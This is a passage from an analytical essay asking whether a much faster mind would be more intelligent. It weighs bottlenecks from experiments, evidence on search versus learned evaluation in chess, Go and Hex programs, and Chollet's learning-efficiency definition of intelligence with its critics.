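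The three forms differ in direct reach, meaning that each is especially good at different tasks. But Bostrom holds that their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually create the others. For instance, a fast enough team of human engineers might design a mind of higher quality and give it the problem. If he is right, speed can indirectly substitute for quality.

The claim that speed leads to quality assumes a mind that can already work out how to improve minds. Without that ability, even a very fast mind, like the sped-up dog's in Vinge's thought experiment, would never design a better one. We don't yet know how far human minds could take the work of improving minds.

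The summary adds its own argument that a single fast mind could do at least as well as a comparable group, because it could try the group's various approaches one after another. This may be true of some minds, but according to *Einstein-Years* it wasn't true of Einstein, whose approach was the product of everything he had done before.

Someone might also argue that enough speed could remove any limit on people, though not on dogs. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation by hand, so she could simulate a mind much better than her own. Yudkowsky considers a version in which someone who is incapable of understanding linear algebra, but is immortal and never bored, simulates von Neumann on a very long paper tape. He thinks she still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because nothing in her own brain would represent it.

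The argument also fails in practice. Yudkowsky mentions a crude estimate of 10^16 operations a second for a human brain. At one operation a second, she would need about 300 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought, and a thousandfold speed-up would reduce this to 300,000 years. She would also need a complete description of von Neumann's brain before she started. All the mathematical talent would be in that description, and speed wouldn't help her write it.

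### Waiting for experiments

Pinker's remaining objection was that science depends on what happens in the world. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials would produce data no faster, so speeding up the scientists a thousandfold wouldn't speed up science a thousandfold. Aaronson had partly allowed for this. His Einstein could propose experiments to ordinary physicists, although the wait would be excruciating, since a month-long experiment would feel like 83 years to him.

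How much faster thinking speeds up a project depends on how much of the project is waiting. If waiting for things to happen in the world takes a fraction w of the project's time and thinking takes the rest, then thinking a thousand times as fast makes the whole project 1/(w + (1 − w)/1000) times as fast.

| Share of time spent waiting | Gain in speed for the whole project |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times |
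| 0.1% | 500 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times |

If a project spends a tenth of its time waiting, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster will speed it up about tenfold, and even faster thought cannot raise the speedup above ten. If a new drug takes one year of thought and four years of trials, that mind will need four years and nine hours to develop it.

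How much faster thinking would help depends on the field. Yudkowsky puts mathematics at one extreme, because it consists almost entirely of thinking. (He wrote in 2013 that computers rarely helped mathematicians, which is no longer true.) He puts astronomy and particle physics at the other extreme. He suggests that thinking twice as fast would do little for astronomers, because they are short of telescope time.

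He believes thought limits most research more than equipment does, because most laboratories close at night so the researchers can sleep, whereas nobody would leave a great telescope idle. I'm not sure this follows. Cells keep growing in an incubator overnight, and the researchers may have gone home because they had nothing to do until morning.

Relativity is an unusually favourable example of what speed could achieve. Araújo pointed out that special relativity rests on Newtonian mechanics and classical electromagnetism, both of which, by his dating, were in place by 1862. A fast enough mind might have found it 43 years early without any new experiments, but nobody could have found the Standard Model without them.

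In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". He argues that no intelligence could discover how the human body works by reading all the existing scientific literature and contemplating it. That would take many experiments, whose results would often contradict one another and call for more experiments. In an earlier post from 2008, he wrote that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that nobody can hurry the metabolism of a cell.

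*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to the earlier post, argues that people have often had all the evidence and materials they needed for an idea and still missed it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first known flight was in 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device with about thirty gears that showed the positions of the sun, moon and planets. More than 1,400 years passed before anyone made anything comparable.

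If 1,400 years of ordinary thinking was all that separated the two, a thousandfold speed-up would have cut the gap to 17 months. But the ancient world had plenty of clever people and many centuries to think, and apparently nobody thought of a balloon. This seems to weaken the search view, because the problem looks more like what people were inclined to try than a shortage of thinking time. *Think Twice* itself attributes much of later progress to the scientific method, which improved how people think rather than how fast.

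According to the reply, a superintelligence could also run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once and choose more useful ones. Faster thinking helps most directly with choosing experiments. A scientist with good judgement and 83 years to plan each month's experiment might learn from ten experiments what a hastier colleague would learn from a thousand. Each experiment she avoids reduces the share of time she spends waiting.

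But if she wants to know whether a treatment is still safe after ten years, and nothing already known settles the matter, she would still have to wait ten years. Kelly is right that experiments set a minimum time for some discoveries. His critic makes a fair point that we don't know how much longer than that minimum these discoveries now take.

Yudkowsky asks us to imagine a civilisation of fast thinkers shut in a box with a slow internet connection. It draws every possible conclusion from the data it has while looking for quicker ways to affect the world. It would surely invest in faster instruments, but building them also takes time, and Yudkowsky accepts that this might hold back even a very capable AI for a while.

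### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

The same limit applies to an argument that machines could soon think at almost any speed. Suppose engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, then run as simulations on the faster machines. Their next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 4, their speed would grow without limit within four years. But if each new generation of chips also needs three months in a factory that doesn't get faster, there can be at most four doublings a year.

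Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, distinguishes a speed explosion like this one from an intelligence explosion, in which machines create ever more intelligent machines. Thinking could get faster indefinitely without getting any better. Davis imagined videotaping the whole of human history and playing the tape at a thousand times the speed. Everything would happen a thousand times as fast, but Davis asked, "So what?" Nobody on the tape would be any cleverer. A mind benefits from a speed-up only when something else stays slow, such as a rival, a disease or a deadline.

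Yudkowsky has changed his mind about this. At seventeen he used to ask what would happen once computers that doubled in speed every eighteen months were doing the research. By 2013 he thought faster hardware was unlikely to be a key factor throughout an intelligence explosion and expected better algorithms to matter more.

### Is there one quantity to multiply?

A mind a thousand times faster would be a thousand times more intelligent only if intelligence were a quantity one could multiply, and Aaronson's opponents deny that it is. Pinker compares the general intelligence that psychologists measure to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how a car moves. Davis doubts that Jane Austen and Ramanujan owed their achievements to the same mental gifts. The Technium points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel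 can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

Pinker observed that a basketball strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of Aaronson's blog, answered this part of the argument well by pointing out that the same player can work out a strategy for either set of rules. There may be countless intelligent strategies but one fairly general ability to come up with them.

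Aaronson's thought experiment doesn't depend on whether intelligence is a single quantity. Even if Einstein's mind was a collection of separate mechanisms, running his brain faster would speed up all of them. Aaronson said he had no great interest in the dispute if it came down to what deserves the name "superintelligence". Davis thought the word mattered, because people who picture intelligence as a single quantity will expect too much from having more of it.

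Davis seems right about that, because what a speed-up does to intelligence depends on how one measures it. If the measure is how many routine problems a mind solves in a day, a thousandfold speed-up multiplies it by a thousand. If it's the longest combination lock the mind can open by blind guessing in a lifetime, the same speed-up adds three digits. If it's the range of problems the mind could solve given unlimited time, the speed-up adds nothing.

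## Search and learned judgement in chess and Go programs

Chess and Go avoid much of this measurement problem. Their rules are exact, every game has a result, and an experimenter can give one copy of a program twice as much time as another and compare their scores. The programs can also try out moves internally, without waiting for events in the world, so if speed can replace learning anywhere, it should do so here.

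### What a rating gap means

Players and programmers measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict how two opponents will score against each other. If one player's rating is D points higher, her expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. Her expected score is 64% with a 100-point lead, 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Each additional 100 rating points multiplies the ratio of her expected score to her opponent's by about 1.8.

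Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 to everybody's rating wouldn't change the predictions. For the same reason, ratings from separate groups of opponents aren't directly comparable.

### Faster chess programs

A chess program can seldom search to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function. The program uses these scores to choose a move, though they can be wrong. In early programs, the evaluation function was a formula that counted pieces and other features of the position.

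In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, had it play against itself at different search depths. A version that looked three plies ahead scored 4 of 20 points against one that looked four ahead, a gap of about 240 rating points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 of 20 against the five-ply version, a gap of about 170. Thompson then played every depth from four to nine against every other, with twenty games in each match.

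The rule of thumb from that period was that doubling a machine's speed gained it 100 rating points and each extra ply gained it 250. The two figures agree, because an extra ply took about 5.5 times as long, or roughly two and a half doublings. But Belle's gains shrank above a rating of about 2,000. Luck alone can easily shift the result of twenty games by 80 points. Thompson didn't test greater depths because the games took too long.

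IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, compared with Belle's 160,000. That is a little over ten doublings, which at 100 points each should have added about 1,000 points to Belle's rating, which Thompson put at roughly 2,300. A machine rated 3,300 should have taken about 95% of the points from Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800, but Deep Blue won by only 3½ to 2½. Six games are too few to measure a rating precisely, but the doublings were probably worth much less than 100 points each by then, especially as Deep Blue's designers had also improved the evaluation. Even so, Deep Blue won using the kind of massive search that Newell and Simon had thought unpromising.

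Later measurements also show the gains shrinking, though not for every program. The web page *time odds matches* (October 2021) reports 35,750 games, many between copies of the same program with unequal thinking time. The table shows how many rating points four of the programs gained from each doubling of their average time per move.

| Program (approximate rating) | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
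|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 (2,700) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Clover 2.4 (3,200) | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Stockfish 11 (3,500) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Stockfish 14 (3,700) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

Fruit gained slightly more than the old rule predicts, and its gains showed little sign of slowing down. Stockfish 14 gained far less, partly because strong programs usually draw. When one copy of Stockfish 14 had eight seconds a move and the other had sixteen, they drew 89% of their games. Even if the copy with more time had won all the others, it would have gained only 38 points. A contributor to the programmers' forum TalkChess argues in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that a program that already plays almost perfectly can't gain much from extra time. Extra speed might keep helping for longer on a problem with no such ceiling.

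Another possible reason is that a program with better judgement needs to look ahead less. Stockfish 14 evaluates positions with a small neural network, whereas Stockfish 11 used a handwritten formula. The table can't separate the two explanations, because Stockfish 14 both evaluates positions better and draws more often.

The figures for Fruit give the search view some support. Fruit is about 1,000 points weaker than Stockfish 14 and gained an average of 118 points per doubling. At that rate, it would catch up after eight or nine doublings, when running roughly 360 times as fast. But these matches tested it only up to four doublings, and *time odds matches* calls ratings calculated from such self-play "imaginary".

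Better selection and evaluation have also saved modern chess programs an enormous amount of work. According to *Computer Chess Strength*, another TalkChess discussion, searching an extra ply now adds only about 50 rating points but often takes less than double the time, because the search skips so many moves. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) relies on a published calibration that rates Stockfish 13 at about 3,230 when it examines only 200,000 positions a move. The two programs' ratings aren't on the same scale, but Deep Blue examined that many positions in a thousandth of a second, and 180,000 times as many in a three-minute move.

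### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

Go offers many more moves at each turn than chess, and nobody had found a good formula for evaluating a position. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) described as its own teacher, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains how its learning and search work together.

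A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses the probabilities to decide which moves to explore and the estimate to evaluate the positions they lead to. It does this in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in many short runs called simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and at every step picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that passed through the move. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a high P therefore gets tried early, but the search picks it less often if the positions it leads to keep scoring badly.

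When a simulation reaches a position the search hasn't seen, the network evaluates it, and the result goes into the averages for all the moves that led there. During training the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, in about 0.4 seconds, and chose moves according to how often the simulations had picked them. The researchers used these games to adjust the network, bringing its probabilities closer to the choices the search had made and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then guided the next round of searches.

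The program ran 1,600 simulations a move throughout its training. At first the network's weights were random, and so was the program's play. After three hours it chased captures like a human beginner, and after 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Since the number of simulations hadn't changed, the improvement came from what the network had learned.

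Silver and colleagues later trained a larger network for 40 days. With five seconds of search per move, it had a rating of 5,185. When it played the move it gave the highest probability, without searching, its rating was 3,055. By the Elo formula, the gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to one in favour of the version with search, though the formula is not very reliable for gaps this large.

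Search therefore made a well-trained network much stronger. Yet the network on its own came within 90 rating points of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and had beaten the European champion. The contributions of search and learning can't simply be added up, because search was useless before the network had learned anything, and the network learned from the results of search. Even when the finished program chose its moves without search, it relied on training that had included 29 million games played with search.

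### How much training replaces how much search

The historical record can't show how much search is worth a given amount of learned judgement, because programs got more computing power and better methods at the same time. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds that a tenfold increase in computing power went with an average gain of 246 points in Go, and that differences in computing power explain 49% of the variation in performance. Many of the later programs were probably better designed too, so the 246 points don't measure the effect of speed alone.

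Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, varied training and search separately in programs that play Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaGo Zero's general method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved copies as they improved. Between random and perfect play, a tenfold increase in training compute added roughly 500 rating points.

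On the 9×9 board he also varied how much the finished programs searched. For each tenfold increase in training, a program could be just as strong with about a fifteenth of the computing during play, until there was no search left to cut.

Extra training reduces total computing only if the program plays enough moves, because a program trains once but searches at every move. Let T be the computing used in training and S the computing used to search for one move. Ten times as much training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of S on every move, so total computing falls only after about 9.6 × T/S moves. If training used as much computing as a million moves' worth of search, that would take about 9.6 million moves. A program that will play a single game should therefore rely on search rather than extra training, which is worthwhile for a program that will play for years.

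Jones was surprised by how little extra training was needed to replace search, since a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. He also found that a program with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of the games. The odds are the same if each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. Perhaps training in Hex amounts to collecting strategies and playing the best one, which would fit the view that learning is itself a search. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence. He saw none of the sudden jumps in performance that a key insight might cause, but suggests that this could be peculiar to Hex.

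*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) later covered Connect Four and Pentago, where playing strength rises with training in much the same way, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). That supports Jones's finding about training, but it doesn't show that the fifteen-to-ten rate holds in those games. The 2022 paper also points out that learning and search can conflict in practice, because a larger network may learn more from the same training but takes longer to evaluate each position, so it can't search as many under a time limit.

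Braun's results show how search trades off against learned judgement in chess. He spent two and a half days training a program like AlphaGo Zero on one machine with eight graphics cards, which he rented for $43.20. He also trained a second network, about a thirteenth the size of the first, on positions from the first network's games, and then tested both with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Rating of the large network | Rating of the small network |
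|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | not reported |
| 100 | 2,456 | not reported |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | not reported |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

The large network gained about 800 points from its first hundred searches, but only 137 from the last tenfold increase. With 100,000 searches, the small network was about as strong as the large one with 1,000. If the small network kept gaining 176 points from every tenfold increase, it would need about 14 million searches per move to reach 3,251, and the gains would probably shrink before then.

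In two comparisons, a weak network did not catch up with a stronger one when both searched more, which suggests that search does not simply make up for poor judgement. In the earlier one, Braun found that a small network trailed the larger one it had learned from by 176 points when each made 25 searches, and by 258 when each made 250. He concluded that deeper search had amplified the better network's advantage. The table above shows the gap narrowing slightly instead, from 417 points to 378, but each match was only 100 games, so that could be chance. Even if the narrowing is real, 100,000 searches came nowhere near making up for the difference in what the networks had learned.

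### Chess without explicit search

Some chess programs play by learned judgement alone, with no search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15 billion evaluations, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network to predict the evaluations. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without working through the opponent's replies.

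The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It couldn't have done this by memorising positions, since nearly every game soon reaches one that wasn't in its training data. But its rating against other programs on the site was only 2,299. Fast games also suit the network because they leave people little time to look ahead, which it doesn't need to do.

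Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament in which programs played with and without search. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same principles.

| Program | Choosing by move probabilities alone | Choosing by evaluations alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

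Leela's evaluations alone made it almost as strong as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network had replaced nearly all of that search. But adding 400 simulations to Leela raised its rating by 440 points. The network trained on Stockfish's evaluations had a rating of 2,299 in this tournament, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that produced them. With that gap, the network would be expected to score about 9% of the points in games against Stockfish.

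Networks of this kind compare better with AlphaZero on puzzles than in full games. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that an improved training method let one match AlphaZero with 400 simulations at solving chess puzzles. In Ruoss and colleagues' results, the two were almost level on puzzles, at 95.4% and 95.6%, but AlphaZero was 171 points ahead in the tournament. Solving a puzzle means finding a winning sequence, while a game also requires getting through dozens of ordinary positions without a serious mistake.

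In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the Leela team objected that Ruoss and colleagues had focused on copying a search-based program rather than making the strongest possible network. The Leela team's own networks learn from self-play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) says that a later Leela network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone, without even scoring the legal moves one by one. In one test it won all five games against a person rated above 2,100, but this is a weak test of the claim because a grandmaster would be expected to do the same.

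It is also hard to rule out that such a network searches in some sense. Its calculations could include possible replies, and researchers have examined an older Leela network for signs of this. Any such search would have to be short, because BT4 has only 15 layers and information passes through each once, whereas a tree search can continue for as long as there is time left.

The strongest programs still combine search with learned judgement. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from 19 April 2026 of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela with search. Stockfish's network is small and designed for speed, so at the top, quick evaluation of more positions currently beats more elaborate evaluation of fewer.

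### Where there is no scoreboard

In these games, search and learning can replace each other at a measurable rate, at least over part of the range. This is good evidence for the weak search view but much weaker evidence for the strong one, because the programs that gained most from search already had a good generator and checker.

The trade-off between search and learned judgement also depends on conditions that few other problems meet. A chess program can look ahead without error because the rules determine the position after each move. The rules also determine who won, and checking the result takes almost no computation. AlphaGo Zero could therefore collect the results of 4.9 million games in three days, whereas someone learning to run a company might see the results of a few dozen major decisions in a career.

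Even in chess, the checker can go wrong, as it did in an earlier version of Braun's program. To save computing, he searched less in very long games and left their endings out of most of the training. The program got worse at turning a winning position into a win, so more games reached the maximum length without a result. The training procedure labelled those games using a shallow search that was often unreliable, and the network learned from the labels. At the worst point, more than a third of the new training positions had such labels. Braun could tell that something was wrong because he could play the program against Stockfish and count the wins.

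A doctor choosing a treatment has no such opponent to test herself against. She can't play a patient's illness forward 1,600 times to see which treatment ends in recovery unless she has a model of the disease that predicts how the patient will respond. If the model is wrong, a longer search could find a treatment that works only in the model. She would need to learn more about the disease before searching faster would be worthwhile.

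## Learning as the measure of intelligence, and the reply that learning is search

A person who plays chess like a grandmaster is probably intelligent, but a program that plays as well may not be. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the person must have been good at learning. The program may owe its skill to its programmers, or to more practice games than anyone could play in a lifetime. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet concluded that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence in a machine, because a developer can give a program as much skill as she likes through built-in knowledge or training data. In his view, a chess program is only the product of its programmers' intelligence.

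Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The idea is much older than his paper. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) quotes the psychologist H. Woodrow's description of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Chollet's formula is an attempt to compare two learners who both have this capacity, which Woodrow's phrase gives no way to do.

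### Chollet's formula

Chollet separates a learner from the skills it learns. The learner practises a task and then produces a "skill program", a fixed procedure for doing that task. The skill program faces new situations with no further help from the learner, and its average score is its skill. The learner's intelligence is

I = average over T of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- T stands for a task. The average covers the system's scope, which is every task that the evaluator values and the system can learn to do well enough.
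- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω is the value the evaluator puts on reaching it. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that don't matter to people.
- C is a curriculum, the whole series of situations, answers and feedback that the system meets in training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that sometimes fails to learn scores less.
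- GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far good performance on new situations differs from what was enough in training.
- P stands for priors, the relevant information the system has before training.
- E is experience, the information the system receives in training that is both relevant to the task and new to the system.

GD, P and E are each a fraction of the length of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. GD is the fraction of that program that someone would still have to write if they already had the shortest program that does perfectly in training and whatever the system knew at the start.

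Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is that every number above zero is true. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Both programs fit the training points perfectly, so a checker with only those points would have passed either. Chollet thinks this is why children study things that seem useless, since a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get the most sweets would be badly prepared for life at eleven.

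### Equal skill and unequal learning

Suppose the shortest program that plays a card game well enough is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge and need the other 800 from lessons. The quick learner absorbs each lesson the first time. The slow learner needs each lesson twice, and both times count as experience because the lesson is still new to it the second time. A third system, the ready-made player, has all 1,000 bits built in.

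All three end up playing equally well. To keep the arithmetic simple, let ω and θ be 1, let both learners be certain to succeed, and let their generalisation difficulty be one half.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Ready-made player | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

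The ready-made player scores zero because nothing about the game is new to it. This fits the strong learning view, on which a machine that performs well but can't learn isn't intelligent. But Chollet designed the formula to give this result, so it isn't evidence that the result is correct, and he didn't claim it was. He wrote that many definitions of intelligence may be valid, and that he wanted one that would be useful to researchers.

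### Where computing time comes in

The formula does not include computing time. If engineers ran the slow learner a thousand times faster, it would finish its lessons sooner but still score 0.28. Chollet lists time, computation, energy and risk as factors the formula could include, but he left them out because he thought efficient use of information was the most useful goal for AI research at the time.

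Speed can still affect the score indirectly. Suppose the slow learner looks for a rule that explains each lesson, but can try only a thousand rules before the next lesson starts. If it could try a million, it might find the right rule the first time and not need the lesson repeated. It would then learn as efficiently as the quick learner, only because it searched faster.

The omission also means that searching through an astronomical number of programs after every lesson doesn't lower a system's measured intelligence. One of Chollet's examples of an intelligent system is a program synthesis engine, software that writes a program to fit a few examples, and an obvious way to build one is to search among possible programs. His definition measures how much a system gets out of its data and leaves open how it does so. Someone could therefore accept the definition and still believe that all learning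 is search.

### Two rival definitions

Chollet reports that in 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about seventy definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They called their formal version universal intelligence. Their summary mentions neither learning nor speed. Chollet argues that it implies learning, since an agent has to learn any task it wasn't prepared for. But a machine that came with a good program for every environment would meet the definition without learning anything. Speed would matter only in environments with deadlines, such as when a driver has to brake.

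Eliezer Yudkowsky describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation". Optimisation means steering events towards the outcomes an agent prefers, and "cross-domain" excludes agents that can do this in only one field. An efficient agent does it with few resources. Time is a resource, so speeding up an agent makes it more efficient in one way, but it still needs the same number of computing steps. Learning a better method might greatly reduce that number. Yudkowsky's phrase again only implies learning, because an agent could hardly do well in many unfamiliar fields without it.

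The definitions therefore differ on whether a thousandfold speed-up makes an agent more intelligent. It does by Yudkowsky's definition. It does by Legg and Hutter's only if the agent then achieves more of its goals, and by Chollet's only if the agent also learns more from the same data.

### Objections to learning efficiency

In *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue between a computer scientist and his former student, Gurevich (2024) objects that Chollet's numbers depend on the choice of programming language. A program's length varies between languages, but mathematicians usually ignore the difference because it never exceeds a fixed number of bits. Chollet's terms, however, are fractions, and adding the same number to the top and bottom of a fraction can change it greatly. Gurevich imagines a language in which every length is a million bits greater. A generalisation difficulty of 1/100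 then becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1.

In such a language, the quick learner among the card players would score 1,000.5, the slow learner about 556 and the ready-made player 1,000. The ready-made player, which learns nothing, would then score almost as high as the best learner.

Gurevich agrees that one could choose a language with as little as possible built in. But no algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program for every task, or even get within a fixed margin of it, so Chollet's formula isn't a practical way to score real systems. Gurevich thinks the formula is best used as inspiration and that Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on it.

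Gurevich also doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning, though he accepts that such learning is a sign of it. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant replied that anyone proposing such a model has to specify which real phenomenon it describes, and he doubted that any model could match a concept as sprawling as intelligence. Gurevich's own idea of efficient learning includes using less computation, which Chollet's formula ignores. That would reward a learner for needing fewer steps, but not for taking the same steps faster.

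Chen objects that many studies find that children learn better than adults, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the definition captures what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. It's less of a problem for defenders of the weak learning view, who can say that adults lose some ability to learn but gain in other respects.

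Chen's other objections are weaker. One is that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, which would make them far more intelligent than people. But that is a measure of how fast they take in data, and by Chollet's formula a system that needs more data to reach the same skill scores less. (Chen describes the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet's formula divides by the data used and leaves computing power out.)

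Another objection is that learners don't improve at a constant rate. One student may learn quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slow down, while another starts slowly but eventually overtakes her. Chollet can deal with this by fixing the level of skill first, as he recommends. The first student is then the better learner if the standard is 80%, and the second may be if it is 99%. But then there may be no answer to which of them is the better learner overall.

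Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares five families of definitions of artificial general intelligence and gives the best case for and against Chollet's. The case for it is that high scores on familiar tasks can hide an inability to cope with unfamiliar ones. The case against it is that any test of learning has to use particular tasks, and the ARC puzzles Chollet designed to test learning may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Aguilera Briones also argues that evidence about what a system can do won't settle which definition to use, because the definitions differ on what a system must achieve.

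### Learning as a search for behaviour

A defender of the search view can accept Chollet's definition. The best reply is to agree that learning matters as much as he thinks, and to argue that learning is itself a search for behaviours, programs or theories rather than for single answers.

In 1950 Turing described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher". He thought random search would suit learning better than systematic search, because many forms of behaviour would probably satisfy the teacher, and a systematic search might have to get through an enormous block of failures before reaching one.

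Turing's 1948 report describes a machine that learns from reward and punishment, called a P-type machine. Its table of instructions starts largely blank. When it needs a missing instruction, it picks one at random, enters it provisionally and acts on it. A punishment signal cancels the provisional entries, and a reward makes them permanent.

Suppose a P-type machine has to learn whether each of ten kinds of parcel goes left or right, and its teacher responds to every parcel. It has a 50% chance of guessing correctly each time, so it needs an average of two tries for each kind, or twenty in all. If the teacher responded only after a round of ten parcels, one of each kind, and rewarded only a perfect round, a single mistake would cancel all ten choices, and the machine would need an average of 1,024 rounds.

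This is clearly guess-and-check, since the machine chooses at random and the teacher checks its choices. It's also clearly learning, because the machine ends up sorting parcels without guessing. So the search view is right that at least some learning is search.

### What the teacher can tell the pupil

Turing noticed that if rewards and punishments are the only way to reach the pupil, the amount of information that gets through can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Ten choices between left and right therefore take at least ten signals. The P-type machine needs about twenty because after a punishment it goes back to a blank entry and may make the same choice again. A better learner would conclude from the punishment that the parcel goes to the other side, and would need only ten.

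The table shows how long each machine would take to learn all ten kinds if it originally needed one second to make a choice.

| Machine | Teacher takes ten seconds to respond | Teacher responds instantly |
|---|---|---|
| P-type machine | 220 seconds | 20 seconds |
| P-type machine running a thousand times faster | 200 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Better learner at the original speed | 110 seconds | 10 seconds |

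The better learner easily beats the machine that is a thousand times faster when the teacher is slow, but loses by a wide margin when the teacher responds instantly. Speed can make up for inefficient learning only if feedback arrives quickly enough, as it did when AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Speed would do little for a system that learns from yearly harvests.

Turing also thought that rewards and punishments could only be part of teaching. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and remarked that the child would be very sore by the end. He proposed giving the pupil other channels, such as a language for receiving instructions. A teacher who says "glass to the left, everything else to the right" settles all ten choices at once, without the pupil trying a wrong one.

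Learning by being told is therefore a problem for the claim that all learning is search by the learner. Defenders of the search view can reply that somebody once had to find out where glass should go, and that the pupil had to search for the meanings of the words when it learned the language. Both may be true, but making the pupil faster would not have sped up the teacher's discovery.

### Campbell, Popper and earlier searches

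In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell extended this answer to all knowledge. He held that knowledge grows the way genes change in evolution, through blind variation and selective retention, which means producing variants without knowing which will work and keeping the ones that do. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, quotes his claim that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

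The philosopher Karl Popper similarly described science as a series of conjectures and refutations. Principia Cybernetica Web connects this with his requirement that a scientific theory be falsifiable, because a theory that no observation could contradict can't undergo selection. In ordinary guess-and-check, the visitor with twenty keys can stop when the lock turns, but scientists never finish checking, because a theory that survives one test may fail the next.

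One objection is that people seldom guess blindly. A plumber who finds a leak doesn't choose a tool at random. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* answers that she knows what to try because she remembers what worked and what failed in earlier trial and error. If some of that trial and error was also guided, the guidance came from still earlier trial and error. The entry postulates that every case of knowing what to try can be explained this way.

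Even if the postulate is true, it gives little support to the idea that a faster mind is more intelligent. Much of the search that guides the plumber happened in other people's workshops or over millions of years of evolution, and making her brain a thousand times faster would not have sped up that search. She would use what she knows sooner, but her guesses would not be better guided until she learned more.

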